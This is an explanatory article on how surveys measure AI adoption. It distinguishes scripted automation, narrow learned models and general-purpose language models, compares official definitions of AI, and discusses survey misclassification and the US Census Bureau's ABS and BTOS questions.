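# Measuring how much deployed AI is general-purpose learning and how much is rule-based automation

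## Rules, learned models and what an adoption rate counts

An AI adoption rate is the share of firms, or of another unit such as workers, that report using artificial intelligence in a stated period. Governments and statistical offices publish these rates, and economists use them to judge how far the technology has spread and how it may affect output and jobs. The rates are hard to interpret because people use "artificial intelligence" for both software that follows instructions a programmer wrote and software that runs on numbers a computer worked out from data.

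A hypothetical mid-sized lender runs five systems. A scripted robot copies invoice details from suppliers' web portals into the accounts. An if-then program checks loan applications against the lending policy. A fraud-scoring system gives every card payment a score between 0 and 1. A chatbot on the website offers customers a menu of questions. An assistant built on a large language model drafts letters and summarises contracts for staff. When a government interviewer phones to ask whether the business uses AI, the technology manager says yes.

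The answer is true on almost any definition of AI, but it gives little information about which systems are installed. A manager who thinks of all five systems as AI would say yes with any one of them installed, so the answer fits 31 different combinations of the five. Fifteen of those combinations contain no language model, and seven contain nothing that learned from data.

### What sets the behaviour

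Rule-based automation is software that follows explicit instructions people wrote in advance. The invoice robot is an example of robotic process automation (RPA), which is office software that repeats scripted steps such as clicks and data entry. It involves no physical robot, and in its basic form it learns nothing. The credit check is a small expert system, a program that draws conclusions from facts and rules written down by human specialists. A senior underwriter decided that an applicant with a missed payment in the past year goes to manual review, and a programmer coded that rule. The menu chatbot is rule-based too. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, describes bank chatbots that use decision trees or keyword lists to trigger preset replies, and found that much of the industry used at least this kind.

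To build the fraud score, analysts collected several years of payments, marked the ones that had turned out to be fraud, and ran a procedure that adjusted the score's numerical weights until its output matched the marks as closely as possible. Nobody wrote down what a fraudulent payment looks like. The score is a learned system because its behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data, and a narrow learned system because it does a single job. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, classifies such systems as "analytical AI" and observes that they usually fit into decision processes a firm already has.

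The assistant is also a learned system, but its developer trained it on a very large body of text, and the lender directs it with written instructions. It is a general-purpose model because it can do many tasks without retraining for each one. "General-purpose learning" refers to systems of this kind.

These differences show mainly when something unplanned happens, such as a supplier redesigning its portal and moving the download button. *SHIELDA* (2025), a paper on handling errors in language-model agents, traces the difficulty with unplanned events back to early expert systems, which answered predefined exceptions with fixed responses such as a default rule or a request for human input. RPA scripts inherited this weakness and can fail when a button moves or a field is renamed. A menu chatbot's failures are less obvious. Customers who complained to the CFPB described going in loops because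 their problem was outside the bot's range.

When the fraud-scoring model is given a type of payment that did not exist when the analysts fitted it, it still returns a number between 0 and 1, with no sign that the number is close to a guess. Language models generally handle unfamiliar inputs best, and when they fail, they typically give a fluent wrong answer. Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad (2025), in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?*, gave a language-model agent a web form whose layout changed every round. The agent found the right fields each time, but the software froze before the exercise was over.

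### What a new task costs

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how long it takes to extend each kind of system. Průcha and colleagues built each automation twice, once as a script in UiPath, a commercial RPA package, and once by prompting an agent from the AI company Anthropic that operates a computer through its screen. A price-monitoring job took about 38 minutes to script and about 10 to prompt. A job that reads data off invoices took about 240 minutes to script and about 15 to prompt. Prompting is probably faster, but the exact ratio means little because the team timed each build only once and spent two of the four hours on the invoice script studying documentation and repairing badly formatted output.

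Once built, the scripts performed better than the agent. The invoice script succeeded in all ten runs and took 20 seconds on average, while the agent succeeded in six of ten and took 203 seconds. The agent used an old model, from May 2025, so its success rate is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

An expert system tends to take more work to extend as its rules multiply. A programmer has to handle every corner case separately and then the interactions between cases, according to *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025), a case study on editing programs for industrial robots. An underwriter who wants the credit check to cover self-employed applicants must work out how the new rules interact with the old ones. Moving the fraud score to another job, such as predicting late repayment, requires a new set of labelled examples and refitting the model. To give the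 assistant a new job, someone types a paragraph of instructions and should then check the results.

Rules can still be the better choice. In *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) had a script and a language-model agent fetch breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, in two rounds a week apart. The script made the right decision about what to download 98.9% of the time, took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 US cents per report. The agent was right 96.5% of the time, took 207 seconds and cost 19 cents. The portal's layout stayed the same throughout, which suits a script, and the agent used a small, cheap model, so the result is weak evidence about messier jobs. But a firm with stable portals has good reason to keep its scripts for years, and adoption figures will continue to include them as long as managers call them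 AI.

### Hybrids

The agent in that experiment was only partly a learned system. It decided where to click, but Schulz and colleagues used hand-written code, some of it shared with the script, to filter by date and keyword, download, and check for duplicates. A hybrid system is one in which hand-written rules and learned components both shape the output. The lender's fraud-scoring system becomes a hybrid when a manager decides to block every payment that scores above 0.9.

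Hybrids look common wherever people build with language models. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a platform where users automate processes by connecting blocks on a screen. They looked at what came directly before and after each language-model step. The most common arrangement, at 27%, had an ordinary logic step on both sides, such as a filter or an if-then branch. People had shared these workflows as templates, so the count measures how users design automations, not how often they run them.

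Older rule-based products are moving toward the same mixture. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that many established RPA and workflow platforms now include blocks that call language-model agents, for instance to draft replies to customers' e-mails or to route messages to the right person. If an employee of the lender added such a block to the invoice robot, the robot would change category, but the firm would still answer yes to the interviewer.

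### Firms, workers, applications, tasks and money

Even after rule-based and learned systems are separated, the same economy can have several correct adoption rates, depending on the unit counted. For example, an economy might have one firm with 910 employees and nine with 10 each. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate by firm is 10%. The employment-weighted rate, which is the share of workers whose employer reports using AI, whether or not they use it themselves, is 91%. If 30% of the large firm's staff use AI, the share of workers who use it is 27%.

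Published figures differ by about as much. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares US worker surveys, in which 35% to 40% of workers use AI on the job, with a firm survey that for some time showed adoption of 5% to 7%. The bank's economists attribute most of the gap to wording, because the firm survey asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and a firm that used it only for marketing could truthfully answer no. Readers who find two very different rates therefore need to check whether each survey covered workers or firms, and what it asked, before drawing conclusions about workers and their employers.

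A third possible unit is the AI application, which is one technology used for one purpose in one business function of one organisation. Castellacci argues for this unit because a firm has many different applications, and any firm-level figure averages across them. Of the 44 firm-level studies he reviewed, 13 recorded the kind of AI, and four compared one kind with another. However, counting applications gives general-purpose models more weight than counting products does. The invoice robot remains one application, while the assistant, which the lender bought once, becomes another application every time a department finds a purpose for it.

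Tasks and spending are the remaining candidates. The share of work tasks that people do with AI comes closest to what economists want to know about productivity, but it is hard to collect. Spending is easier to add up, but the total leaves out free chatbots, and the price of AI embedded in purchased software is hidden in the price of the package. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, insists that the unit has to suit the question. A survey of workers, for example, is a poor way to learn why firms lay people off. He also reports that estimates of the share of US businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%. The top figure comes from a survey of executives that counted anything on a list ranging from language models to robotics and autonomous vehicles. In that survey, 54% of firms used language models to generate text, so 24% were counted as AI users only because of something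 else on the list.

Whatever the unit, a yes/no question records nothing about intensity. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) is useful here because the interviewers went on to ask how much. In 3,500 interviews in early 2025, 16% of businesses were using at least one AI technology. In those businesses an average of 30% of staff used it. About half of the adopters (53%) used AI constantly, and a fifth used it less than once a week. If staff at the other businesses used none, the average business had about 5% of its people using AI, which gives a rather different impression from "one in six". (The interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, so use that managers didn't know about is missing.)

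### False yes and false no

Some of the answers are also wrong, and two measures describe these errors: sensitivity, the share of true users that a survey records as users, and specificity, the share of true non-users that it records as non-users. Both are meaningful only once "true user" is defined, which depends on [what the definition of AI includes](#).

 

If a survey is meant to count firms that use a general-purpose model, a lender that has only a menu chatbot, which its vendor sold as "AI", will wrongly answer yes. The CFPB warns of a similar problem for customers, since the label suggests something sophisticated when the system behind it may be rudimentary. Firms can also wrongly answer no when managers don't know what their staff or software are doing. Goldschlag points out that people can work with embedded AI every day without realising it.

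Both kinds of error enter the published figure through one formula, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive for medical tests:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first product represents users who say yes, and the second represents non-users who say yes. Suppose a survey covers 10,000 firms, with a true rate of 5%, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 500 true users, 350 say yes. Of the 9,500 non-users, 5% say yes, which is 475 firms. The total is 825, so the measured rate is 8.25%. Of those 825 yes answers, 475, or 58%, are false, because there are 19 non-users for every user.

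With the same two error rates, the result depends heavily on how common the technology really is:

| True rate | Measured rate | Share of yes answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.65% | 88% |
| 5% | 8.25% | 58% |
| 15% | 14.75% | 29% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 14% |
| 60% | 44% | 5% |

This survey overstates adoption when the true rate is below about 14.3% and understates it when the true rate is higher. Near 14.3%, the measured rate is close to the true rate even though more than a quarter of the yes answers are false.

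Something like this happens with real technologies. Reynolds, Alia and colleagues (2020) compared what Tanzanian farmers said about their maize seed with DNA tests of the maize. The farmers were right in 70% of cases. In 16% they wrongly reported an improved variety, and in 14% they wrongly reported a local one. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the overall adoption rate was off by only two points, even though 30% of the answers were wrong. But anyone using those answers to compare adopters with non-adopters would have put many farmers in the wrong group. *Estimating the productivity impacts of technology adoption in the presence of misclassification* (2018), which also checked farmers' reports against DNA, found that misreporting varied with household characteristics. Misreporting may well vary with firm characteristics too, in which case it would be a mistake to assume the same sensitivity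 for large and small firms.

False ticks also add up when a survey lists many technologies and counts a firm as a user if it ticks any of them. Challen, Chatzilena and colleagues (2024) worked this out for medical panels that test for many germs at once, in *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence*. The specificity of the whole panel is the product of the specificities of its parts. Eight items with a specificity of 99% each give 92%, so nearly 8% of non-users would count as users. With twenty items at 98%, a third of non-users would. The calculation assumes that errors on different items are independent. A manager who misunderstands one item probably misunderstands related items too, so false ticks are likely to add up less in a business survey.

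*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows how to calculate the true rate from the observed rate, given good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Those estimates are hard to get because there is no equivalent of a DNA test for a firm's software, so someone has to inspect it.

### Different speeds

The distinction matters to forecasters because these kinds of system improve and spread at different speeds. An invoice script that takes 20 seconds today will take 20 seconds next year unless somebody rewrites it. Fraud scores improve one firm at a time, when analysts refit them on newer data. A general-purpose model improves when its developer releases a better one, and thousands of customers can switch to it within days. Different firms also tend to adopt different systems. Castellacci cites Danish evidence that firms with science-trained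 staff tend to take up "core AI", while firms whose graduates come from other fields tend to take up generative AI, which produces text and images. If the lender's rivals have owned scripted robots for years and are only now buying assistants, the share of them counted as using AI will barely change, while the share using a general-purpose model will rise from zero.

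## Deciding which systems count as AI

The first decision in measuring AI adoption is how to define AI, because the definition determines whether a lender whose only automation is scripted robots counts as an AI user.

Suppose a country has 1,000 lenders. At 400 of them, the most advanced system is an expert system that checks applications against the lending policy. Another 100 have a fraud score fitted to data, and the remaining 500 have neither. The OECD's definition of AI includes programs that reason from hand-written rules, so the true adoption rate under that definition is 50%. Under the definition that US federal agencies use, only the 100 lenders with fraud scores count, so the rate is 10%. Surveys using the two definitions would produce this gap even if every lender answered accurately.

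### Function, technique and examples

Some definitions identify AI by what a system does. The G20's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Official Statistics*, a 2021 comparison of national surveys, quotes one from France's statistical office, which counted technologies that computerise cognitive tasks people used to perform. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of employer businesses, refers to tasks that normally require human intelligence. Managers can understand these definitions without technical knowledge, but which systems they count depends on what they think requires intelligence. Checking a loan application against a policy used to be a trained clerk's job, so a manager who read the definitions literally would count the if-then program that does it now as AI.

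Opinions about what takes intelligence also change. Optical character recognition, which turns scanned pages into text, uses textbook AI methods, but the OECD's *What is AI?* observes that the public no longer thinks of it as AI. A survey repeated with the same wording over a decade could therefore record a fall in AI adoption even if no respondent had stopped using the technology.

Other definitions classify a system by how it was made, usually by whether it learned from data. This classification doesn't change when popular ideas of AI do, but respondents have to know how the software works to apply it, and a manager who bought the software from a vendor often won't.

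A third approach is to list examples. A Korean government yearbook from 2018 named voice assistants such as Siri, Bixby and Alexa, while Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, lists technologies such as text mining and speech recognition. Lists make questions easy to answer, but they go out of date quickly and give little guidance on anything they leave out.

Whichever approach a statistical office takes, some respondents won't read the definition. The G20 note warns that people filling in business surveys tend to skip introductory text, and that more of them skip it when examples make it longer. Those people answer from whatever idea of AI they already had.

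### The OECD and the European Union

Many other definitions borrow from the OECD's. The version that member countries approved in November 2023 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions, predictions, recommendations or content.

Whether a system counts as AI under the OECD definition depends almost entirely on the word "infers". In everyday use, the word would describe a running program working out an answer. The OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024) extends it to the building of the system, when someone derives a model from data or other input. The model can be built by hand, so the OECD also counts as AI those systems in which an engineer supplies the knowledge and the program does the reasoning. One of its examples is a driving system with the rule that a red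 light means stop. The definition sets no minimum level of complexity, and the OECD concedes that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. It suggests adding criteria to narrow the definition for particular uses. Measuring adoption is surely one of those uses, since the 2019 version was not meant as a statistical definition, according to the earlier G20 note.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, uses nearly the same sentence. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, tries to exclude ordinary software by stating that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But it also includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a program reasons from encoded knowledge. Human experts usually wrote that knowledge down as rules, so an expert system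 seems to be both excluded and included.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in draft in February and in final form in July, mostly count expert systems as AI. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the definition authoritatively. They give early medical-diagnosis programs, built from doctors' knowledge, as a prominent example of AI, but sixteen paragraphs later they mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. They exclude software that only executes fixed rules, such as a database query for customers who bought a product last month. The guidelines probably count a program as AI if it chains rules together to reach conclusions nobody wrote down. A credit check with one rule per situation would then be a borderline case.

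The guidelines also exclude some software that learned from data. They classify certain systems built around established methods, "such as linear or logistic regression", as basic data processing, and suggest that many years of use is a sign that a system belongs in that category. They exclude a learned model that allocates bandwidth on a satellite but include a fraud detector trained on labelled transactions. Lawyers writing about the draft in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) found no obvious logic behind the examples and thought the guidelines had magnified the recital's contradictions.

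That criticism looks fair when tested on chess programs. The OECD discusses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, as a hand-built AI system whose good moves came largely from reasoning about future positions. The European Commission excludes from its definition chess programs that search through moves and replies and score positions with a hand-written formula, which is broadly how Deep Blue worked. The two bodies have almost the same definition, yet they seem to disagree about whether one of the best-known machines in the field's history counts as AI.

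### US federal agencies and insurance regulators

The US government's position on hand-written rules is much clearer. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, governs how federal agencies use AI. It starts from a broad definition in a 2019 defence act, which includes software for tasks that require human-like perception, planning or communication. It then adds "technical context" that narrows the definition according to the technique a system uses.

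The context excludes robotic process automation by name, along with any other system whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". It also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly. This second exclusion would cover software that records a clerk's clicks as they copy an invoice and then replays them.

Under M-25-21, no system is too simple to count as AI, no matter how few parameters it has or how little data it was trained on. A logistic regression with six coefficients therefore counts as AI under this US memo, but probably not under EU rules.

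For hybrid systems, M-25-21 applies only to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system around them. But for agencies' yearly lists of AI uses, the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when unsure, and to include AI embedded in other software. That is sensible for oversight, where an omission is worse than an unnecessary entry, but the resulting counts probably include some systems that a strict reading of the definition would exclude.

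US insurance regulators have distinguished AI from ordinary software most directly. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management, their national association, the NAIC, defines AI in its surveys of car and home insurers as a process in which a system starts to recognise patterns "without being specifically programmed to achieve a pre-determined result". The NAIC contrasts this with a standard algorithm, a set of rules that a computer executes to solve a problem in a predetermined way.

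Insurers have long set prices with generalised linear models, a family of formulas that includes logistic regression. Analysts fit the numbers in these formulas to data, so they are learned systems in the sense used here, but they are also old and familiar. Humphreys (2025) reports in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that regulators excluded these models from their surveys of car and home insurers but included them in their surveys of health and life insurers. The same formula therefore counts as AI at a health insurer but not at a car insurer, and comparisons of the two industries' adoption rates have to allow for this difference.

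The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Health Insurance Survey* (2024) gives unusually specific instructions. It excludes programs that consist solely of if-then rules, phone menus with recorded prompts, and "static scorecards" that always turn the same customer characteristics into the same decision. It includes chatbots only if their prompts are not preprogrammed, so it would exclude a menu chatbot like the lender's. A respondent could use these two lists to classify most of an insurer's software without knowing any theory.

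### A survey of firms and the national accounts

The OECD has also used a much narrower definition than its official one, in a survey of firms it ran with the consultancy BCG and the business school INSEAD. The questionnaire, which appears in the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*, defines AI as a system that "displays intelligent behaviour" and acts with some autonomy. It then describes such systems as processing data "using statistical machine learning" and gives examples ranging from face recognition to recruitment software.

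An expert system does not meet the second sentence of the definition. But respondents next saw screening questions about uses of AI, and the one on logistics gives warehouse automation and "delivery optimisation" as examples without mentioning machine learning. A haulage manager who uses a conventional route planner might well tick the logistics box. Judging a survey like this requires reading the questions as well as the definition, because the examples nearest the tick-box probably influence the answer most.

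The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for calculating GDP and related figures. Its 2025 edition, which the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted in June 2025, is the first to identify AI separately. The draft of its chapter on the digital economy, *Digitalisation*, defines AI by function, as a program's ability to emulate human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. It describes machine learning as something developers often use, not as a requirement. Statistical offices are to record AI as a type of software and, if they can, publish it as a separate item within the software total.

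Statistics based on this definition will be amounts of money, not shares of firms, and accounting rules determine what those amounts include. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance note behind the new treatment, gives the example of a farmer who buys an autonomous tractor, which the accounts record as a tractor. A firm that rents an AI assistant by the month is buying a service, so its own balance sheet shows no AI asset. A country could therefore use AI heavily but record little investment in it, especially if most of its firms subscribe to foreign models.

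### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to the same six systems to show how they differ. The scripted robot is the lender's invoice robot. The expert system is a larger version of the lender's credit check, and it chains rules together. The scorecard is a logistic regression that analysts fitted to past loans. It adds up points for factors such as income and debts to estimate the risk of default. The route optimiser searches for short delivery rounds using a method its programmers wrote, and it has learned nothing from data. The fifth system is an invoice robot that passes difficult e-mails to a language model. The sixth is an invoice script that a language model wrote once and a programmer approved, and it has run unchanged since.

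"Yes" and "no" mark cases where the wording is fairly clear. The other entries are judgements, and a reasonable reader could dispute some of them.

| System | OECD (2023) | EU AI Act with guidelines | US federal agencies | US insurance regulators | OECD/BCG/INSEAD survey | 2025 SNA (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted RPA | Unclear | No | No | No | No | Probably no |
| Expert system | Yes | Probably yes | No | No | No | Probably yes |
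| Logistic-regression scorecard | Probably yes | Probably no | Yes | Car and home: no. Health: depends on form | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Route optimiser | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably no | Unclear | Unclear |
| RPA that calls a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the language-model part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed code written by a language model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Probably no | Probably no | Probably no |

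The robot that calls a language model is the only system classified the same way under all six definitions. Each counts it as AI, so adding one such call can turn a firm from a non-user into a user under any of them. Five of the six lean towards excluding plain RPA, and the OECD's is doubtful only because its explanatory material accepts human-written rules without setting a lower limit. If an adoption figure includes much scripted automation, that is therefore more likely to result from how respondents understood the question than from the official wording.

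Half of the definitions in the table exclude the expert system because they require learning, and the other half include it because they accept reasoning whether or not it was learned. Of the lender's five systems, the federal definition covers two, the fraud score and the assistant. The OECD definition also covers the credit check, for a total of at least three.

Scorecards derived from data are hard to classify. Under the health insurance instructions, a regression that analysts fit to data counts as machine learning, but once they print the result as a fixed table of points, it becomes a static scorecard and no longer counts as AI. Both forms can contain the same numbers and produce the same decisions, so an insurer could report the system either way in good faith.

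Whether the route optimiser counts as AI depends largely on whether a search procedure is a "rule". The OECD lists planning algorithms and combinatorial problem-solvers among its examples of AI systems. The European Commission names "search and optimisation methods" as an AI technique but excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly. Most practical route planners rely on these heuristics. The federal wording could be read either way, because people wrote the search procedure but not the routes it produces.

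The last row, a script written by a language model, is a case that few drafters can have had in mind. The EU excludes rules defined "solely by natural persons", and the US excludes "human-defined rules". Read literally, neither exclusion covers the script. But it runs exactly like one that a programmer typed, so it would be odd to count only one of them as AI. The insurance regulators' wording handles this case better because it depends on whether the rules are preprogrammed, whoever wrote them. The script should probably be classified as rule-based automation, and the writing of it as a use of a general-purpose model. The Office of Management and Budget does something similar when it lists generating code among the common AI uses that agencies report.

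Several of the six definitions distinguish learned systems from hand-written ones, but none separates a narrow learned system, such as the fraud score, from a general-purpose one, such as the assistant. The EU regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter of the AI Act, but the European Commission's guidelines do not cover the difference between these models and AI systems. Someone who wants to know how far general-purpose models have spread will need to ask a further question, even with the strictest definition.

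### Whether technique is the right thing to measure

Sorting systems by technique may seem unnecessary. If a firm no longer needs a clerk to type in invoices, the clerk's work has gone whether a script or a neural network took it over. Economists mostly want to know about output, jobs and wages, so on this view they should ask which tasks software now does and how many hours that saves. Coyle and Poquiz, in *Making AI Count*, don't reject technique as a category, but they raise a similar concern. They note that the new national accounts make AI a distinct asset, while official data still poorly reflect how it changes business processes, service quality and the organisation of work.

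Defining AI by what a system does is also more practical, because managers can describe what a program does for them far more reliably than how it works inside. Technique is also a poor guide to how well a system does a job today. In the trial by Schulz and colleagues, the script beat the language-model agent on accuracy and cost, so a survey that counted only the agent would have missed the better tool. Even the Executive Office of the President, which defines AI by technique in M-25-21, uses effects to decide which systems need strict controls. It calls a system "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as their access to credit or housing.

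Scripts and models belong in the same total when the question is about the past, such as how many hours of typing were automated last year. The case for combining them is much weaker when the question is about the future. Suppose two firms each save 100 hours a week, one with scripts and the other with a language model. To save another 100 hours, the first firm has to find more tasks that suit a script and pay someone to automate each of them. The second may save some of those hours when its supplier releases a better model. Forecasters who know only the hours saved would have to predict the same growth for both firms.

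A trained system, as the OECD points out, may also develop forms of inference that its developers did not envisage.

National accountants defined AI by function, but they also needed information about technique to set a depreciation rate, which is the speed at which an asset loses its value. Ordinary software loses value as it becomes obsolete. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts considered Stitch Fix, a company that posts boxes of clothes to customers and uses AI to help choose them. The system's choices get better as it records what people keep and return. The working group concluded that such systems would most likely depreciate on a different pattern from other software, and the United Nations draft advises assuming a long life for AI programs that learn from experience.

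The reply has weaknesses. Many learned systems don't change once deployed. The AI Act doesn't require a system to keep learning to count as AI, and a fraud score that nobody refits will get worse as fraudsters change their methods. Some hand-written systems improve without anyone rewriting them, such as a chess program or route optimiser that can search more possibilities on a faster computer. Language models also make scripts much easier to write, so the stock of rule-based automation may now grow quickly too, even though each script stays fixed.

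These exceptions suggest that "learned or not" is too coarse a split for forecasting. It is more useful to separate systems that gain new abilities when their supplier improves a shared model from those that gain them only when somebody works on the particular task. General-purpose models fall in the first group, while scripts, expert systems and most narrow learned systems fall in the second. Technique imperfectly indicates which group a system belongs to, but current effects hardly indicate it. Recording technique alongside effects is also practical, because statisticians can merge the categories when they need a single total but cannot later split a total that was collected without them.

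## Reading the United States business surveys

Most estimates of AI use by American firms start from two US Census Bureau surveys, the Annual Business Survey (ABS) and BTOS. The reported rate rose from 3.2% of firms in 2016–2018 to about 25% in autumn 2026. Much of that rise is probably real, since the rate also climbed while the wording stayed the same. But some of it comes from new wording, and most of the questions don't distinguish rule-based automation from learning.

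### Five technologies without the word "AI"

In 2018 the Bureau sent the ABS to about 850,000 private, non-farm firms with employees. The survey included a short module on business technologies that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran had helped design. Researchers later counted a firm as an AI user if it reported using automated guided vehicles, machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing (software that handles human language) or voice recognition. Fewer than 6% of firms did, but they employed about 18% of workers.

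The questionnaire never mentioned AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), a Census Bureau working paper, warns that some of the reported vehicles and voice systems may therefore contain no AI. For example, the survey would count a warehouse cart that follows a wire buried in the floor. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless treats the answers as early AI use and suggests they may show the start of an "AI divide" between places.

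For the 2019 ABS, which went to about 300,000 firms, the Bureau asked about AI by name and supplied a definition. In 2016–2018, 3.2% of firms used AI, and those firms employed 12.6% of workers. The two surveys cover overlapping years, so the lower figure is very unlikely to mean that firms were giving up AI. In the 2018 survey, manufacturing had tied with the information sector (which includes publishing, software and telecoms) at about 12% each. In the 2019 survey, the leading sectors were information, professional services and finance. Guided vehicles and machine vision are largely factory technologies, so the earlier survey's list of five technologies probably explains manufacturing's high rate that year.

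The 2019 module also had separate questions on robotics, dedicated equipment, specialised software and cloud computing. A manager could report a scripted invoice-processing program as specialised software, which probably kept some rule-based automation out of the AI figure. The 3.2% rate may therefore include less rule-based automation than any of the Bureau's other AI rates.

The ABS is slow. In early 2024, the most recent thorough studies based on it still covered 2016–2018, before the current language models existed, so people who want a recent figure generally use BTOS. The ABS continues, and The Census Project's *Follow-up Comments Requested on Revising the Annual Business Survey* (2026) describes plans to merge a separate research-and-development survey into it.

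### The fortnightly question

For BTOS, the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses a year and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each business every 12 weeks. The survey excludes farms.

In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The question listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% at the start to 5.4% by the end of February 2024. Weighted by employment, it rose from about 4.5% to nearly 9%.

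The Bureau had tested the question that summer. Most people understood it, but the most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI. The online form therefore links to the human-intelligence definition from the ABS. That definition also lists types of AI, including "data analytics" and "decision making systems". According to a note in the questionnaire, the Bureau added the definition on 23 October 2023, six weeks after the question first ran, so the 3.7% apparently comes from respondents who answered without it.

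Read literally, the help text would make almost any business with a sales dashboard an AI user. The lender's if-then credit check would also count as AI, because it is a decision-making system that helps produce loans. The menu chatbot would count even without the help text, because the question itself lists "virtual agents" as an example. The assistant that drafts letters for staff might not count, since drafting letters is arguably not producing a service. A manager who followed the instructions exactly could therefore report the lender's hand-written rules and leave out its language model.

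Far more than 5% of American businesses analyse data in some way, so most respondents must have applied a narrower idea of AI than the one behind the link. The low rate of yes answers also limits how many non-users can have wrongly said yes. Even if every yes in September 2023 had come from a business with no AI, only about 4% of non-users would have answered wrongly, so specificity was at least about 96%. But because there were so few true users, many of the yeses could still have been false.

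### People who don't know and people who don't reply

Respondents can also answer "do not know", and about 11% did so when asked about current use. These firms had 49 employees on average, compared with 34 for users and 19 for non-users. Firms that didn't know whether they were using AI but expected to use it within six months averaged 150 employees. The Bureau contacts each company through a single business e-mail address, and in testing, some respondents worked in finance or accounts and were unfamiliar with the company's technical plans. In a large company, such a respondent may not know what the marketing department has installed.

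BTOS rates include firms that answered "do not know" in the total, so that answer has the same effect on the published rate as "no". The ABS researchers excluded these firms. Bonney and colleagues recalculated the February 2024 BTOS rate without them and got 6.0% instead of 5.4%, and 6.0% is the right figure to compare with the 3.2% from the 2019 ABS. If every firm that didn't know was using AI, the February 2024 rate would have been about 16%.

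Non-response may be a bigger problem. BTOS is voluntary, and about 16% of businesses responded in the winter of 2023–24. The response rate was about 10% two years later, when the Bureau ran a second set of AI questions. The Bureau weights the answers to match the business population by state, sector and size, but this doesn't correct the results if AI users are more willing to respond than non-users of the same size in the same sector.

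Suppose 18% of respondents report using AI. If users are one and a half times as likely to respond as non-users, the true rate is about 13%. If non-users are one and a half times as likely to respond, the true rate is about 25%. The large sample (about 117,000 businesses in the second round) keeps random error small but does not reduce the bias from uneven response rates.

### The first supplement and its list of technologies

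From December 2023 to February 2024, the Bureau added 13 questions about AI to BTOS. One, on the types of AI application a business had used in the past six months, comes closer than any other BTOS question to separating kinds of system. Respondents could select any of 17 types, plus "other".

The Bureau changed the list before sending it to businesses. An earlier version, in the Bureau's *Proposed Supplement Questions*, had 18 types, including "expert systems", "decision management systems", "marketing automation" and "robotics process automation". The list that businesses received, shown on Bonney and colleagues' poster of the same name as their paper, left out expert systems and added "using AI" or "based on AI" to six items: marketing automation, data analytics, text analytics, speech recognition, recommendation systems and decision-making systems.

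Those additions are a bit circular, since the respondent still has to decide what AI is. But they make it clear that ordinary mailing software doesn't count as marketing automation "using AI". The Bureau added no such qualifier to RPA or to "virtual agents or chat bots", though both can consist entirely of hand-written rules, as the lender's invoice robot and menu chatbot do. Because the question referred to applications of AI, a careful reader would have ticked RPA only if it involved some AI. A less careful one could easily have taken the missing qualifier to mean that RPA is AI by definition.

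The survey asked businesses this question whether or not they had already reported using AI, because the designers wanted to "cast a wide net". Any business that ticked at least one of the 17 boxes also got the follow-up questions for AI users. A firm that used only scripts could therefore be treated as an AI user after one mistaken tick, and 17 boxes gave it many chances to make one.

These were the most common answers among firms that ticked anything:

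| Type of AI | Share of AI-using firms |
|---|---|
| Marketing automation using AI | 28.4% |
| Virtual agents or chat bots | 21.6% |
| Natural language processing | 19.3% |
| Text analytics using AI | 17.0% |
| Data analytics using AI | 17.0% |
| Speech/voice recognition using AI | 15.9% |
| Other | 15.9% |
| Machine learning | 13.6% |
| Large language models | 11.4% |

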